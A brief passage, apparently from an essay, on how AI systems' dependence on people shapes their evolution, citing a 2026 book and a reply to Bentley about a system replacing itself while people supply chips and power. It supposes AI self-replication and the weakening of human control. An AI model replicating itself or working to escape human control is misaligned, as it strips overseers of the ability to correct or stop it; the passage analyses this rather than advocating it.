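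Dependence on people also affects how such a system would behave. In the evolutionary model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), it can favour AI systems whose behaviour benefits people, and people currently have considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and copied. But the dependence may weaken, and the effects of human control may not last. The reply to Bentley may be right that a system can replace itself while people supply the chips and power, but people can also stop supplying them.
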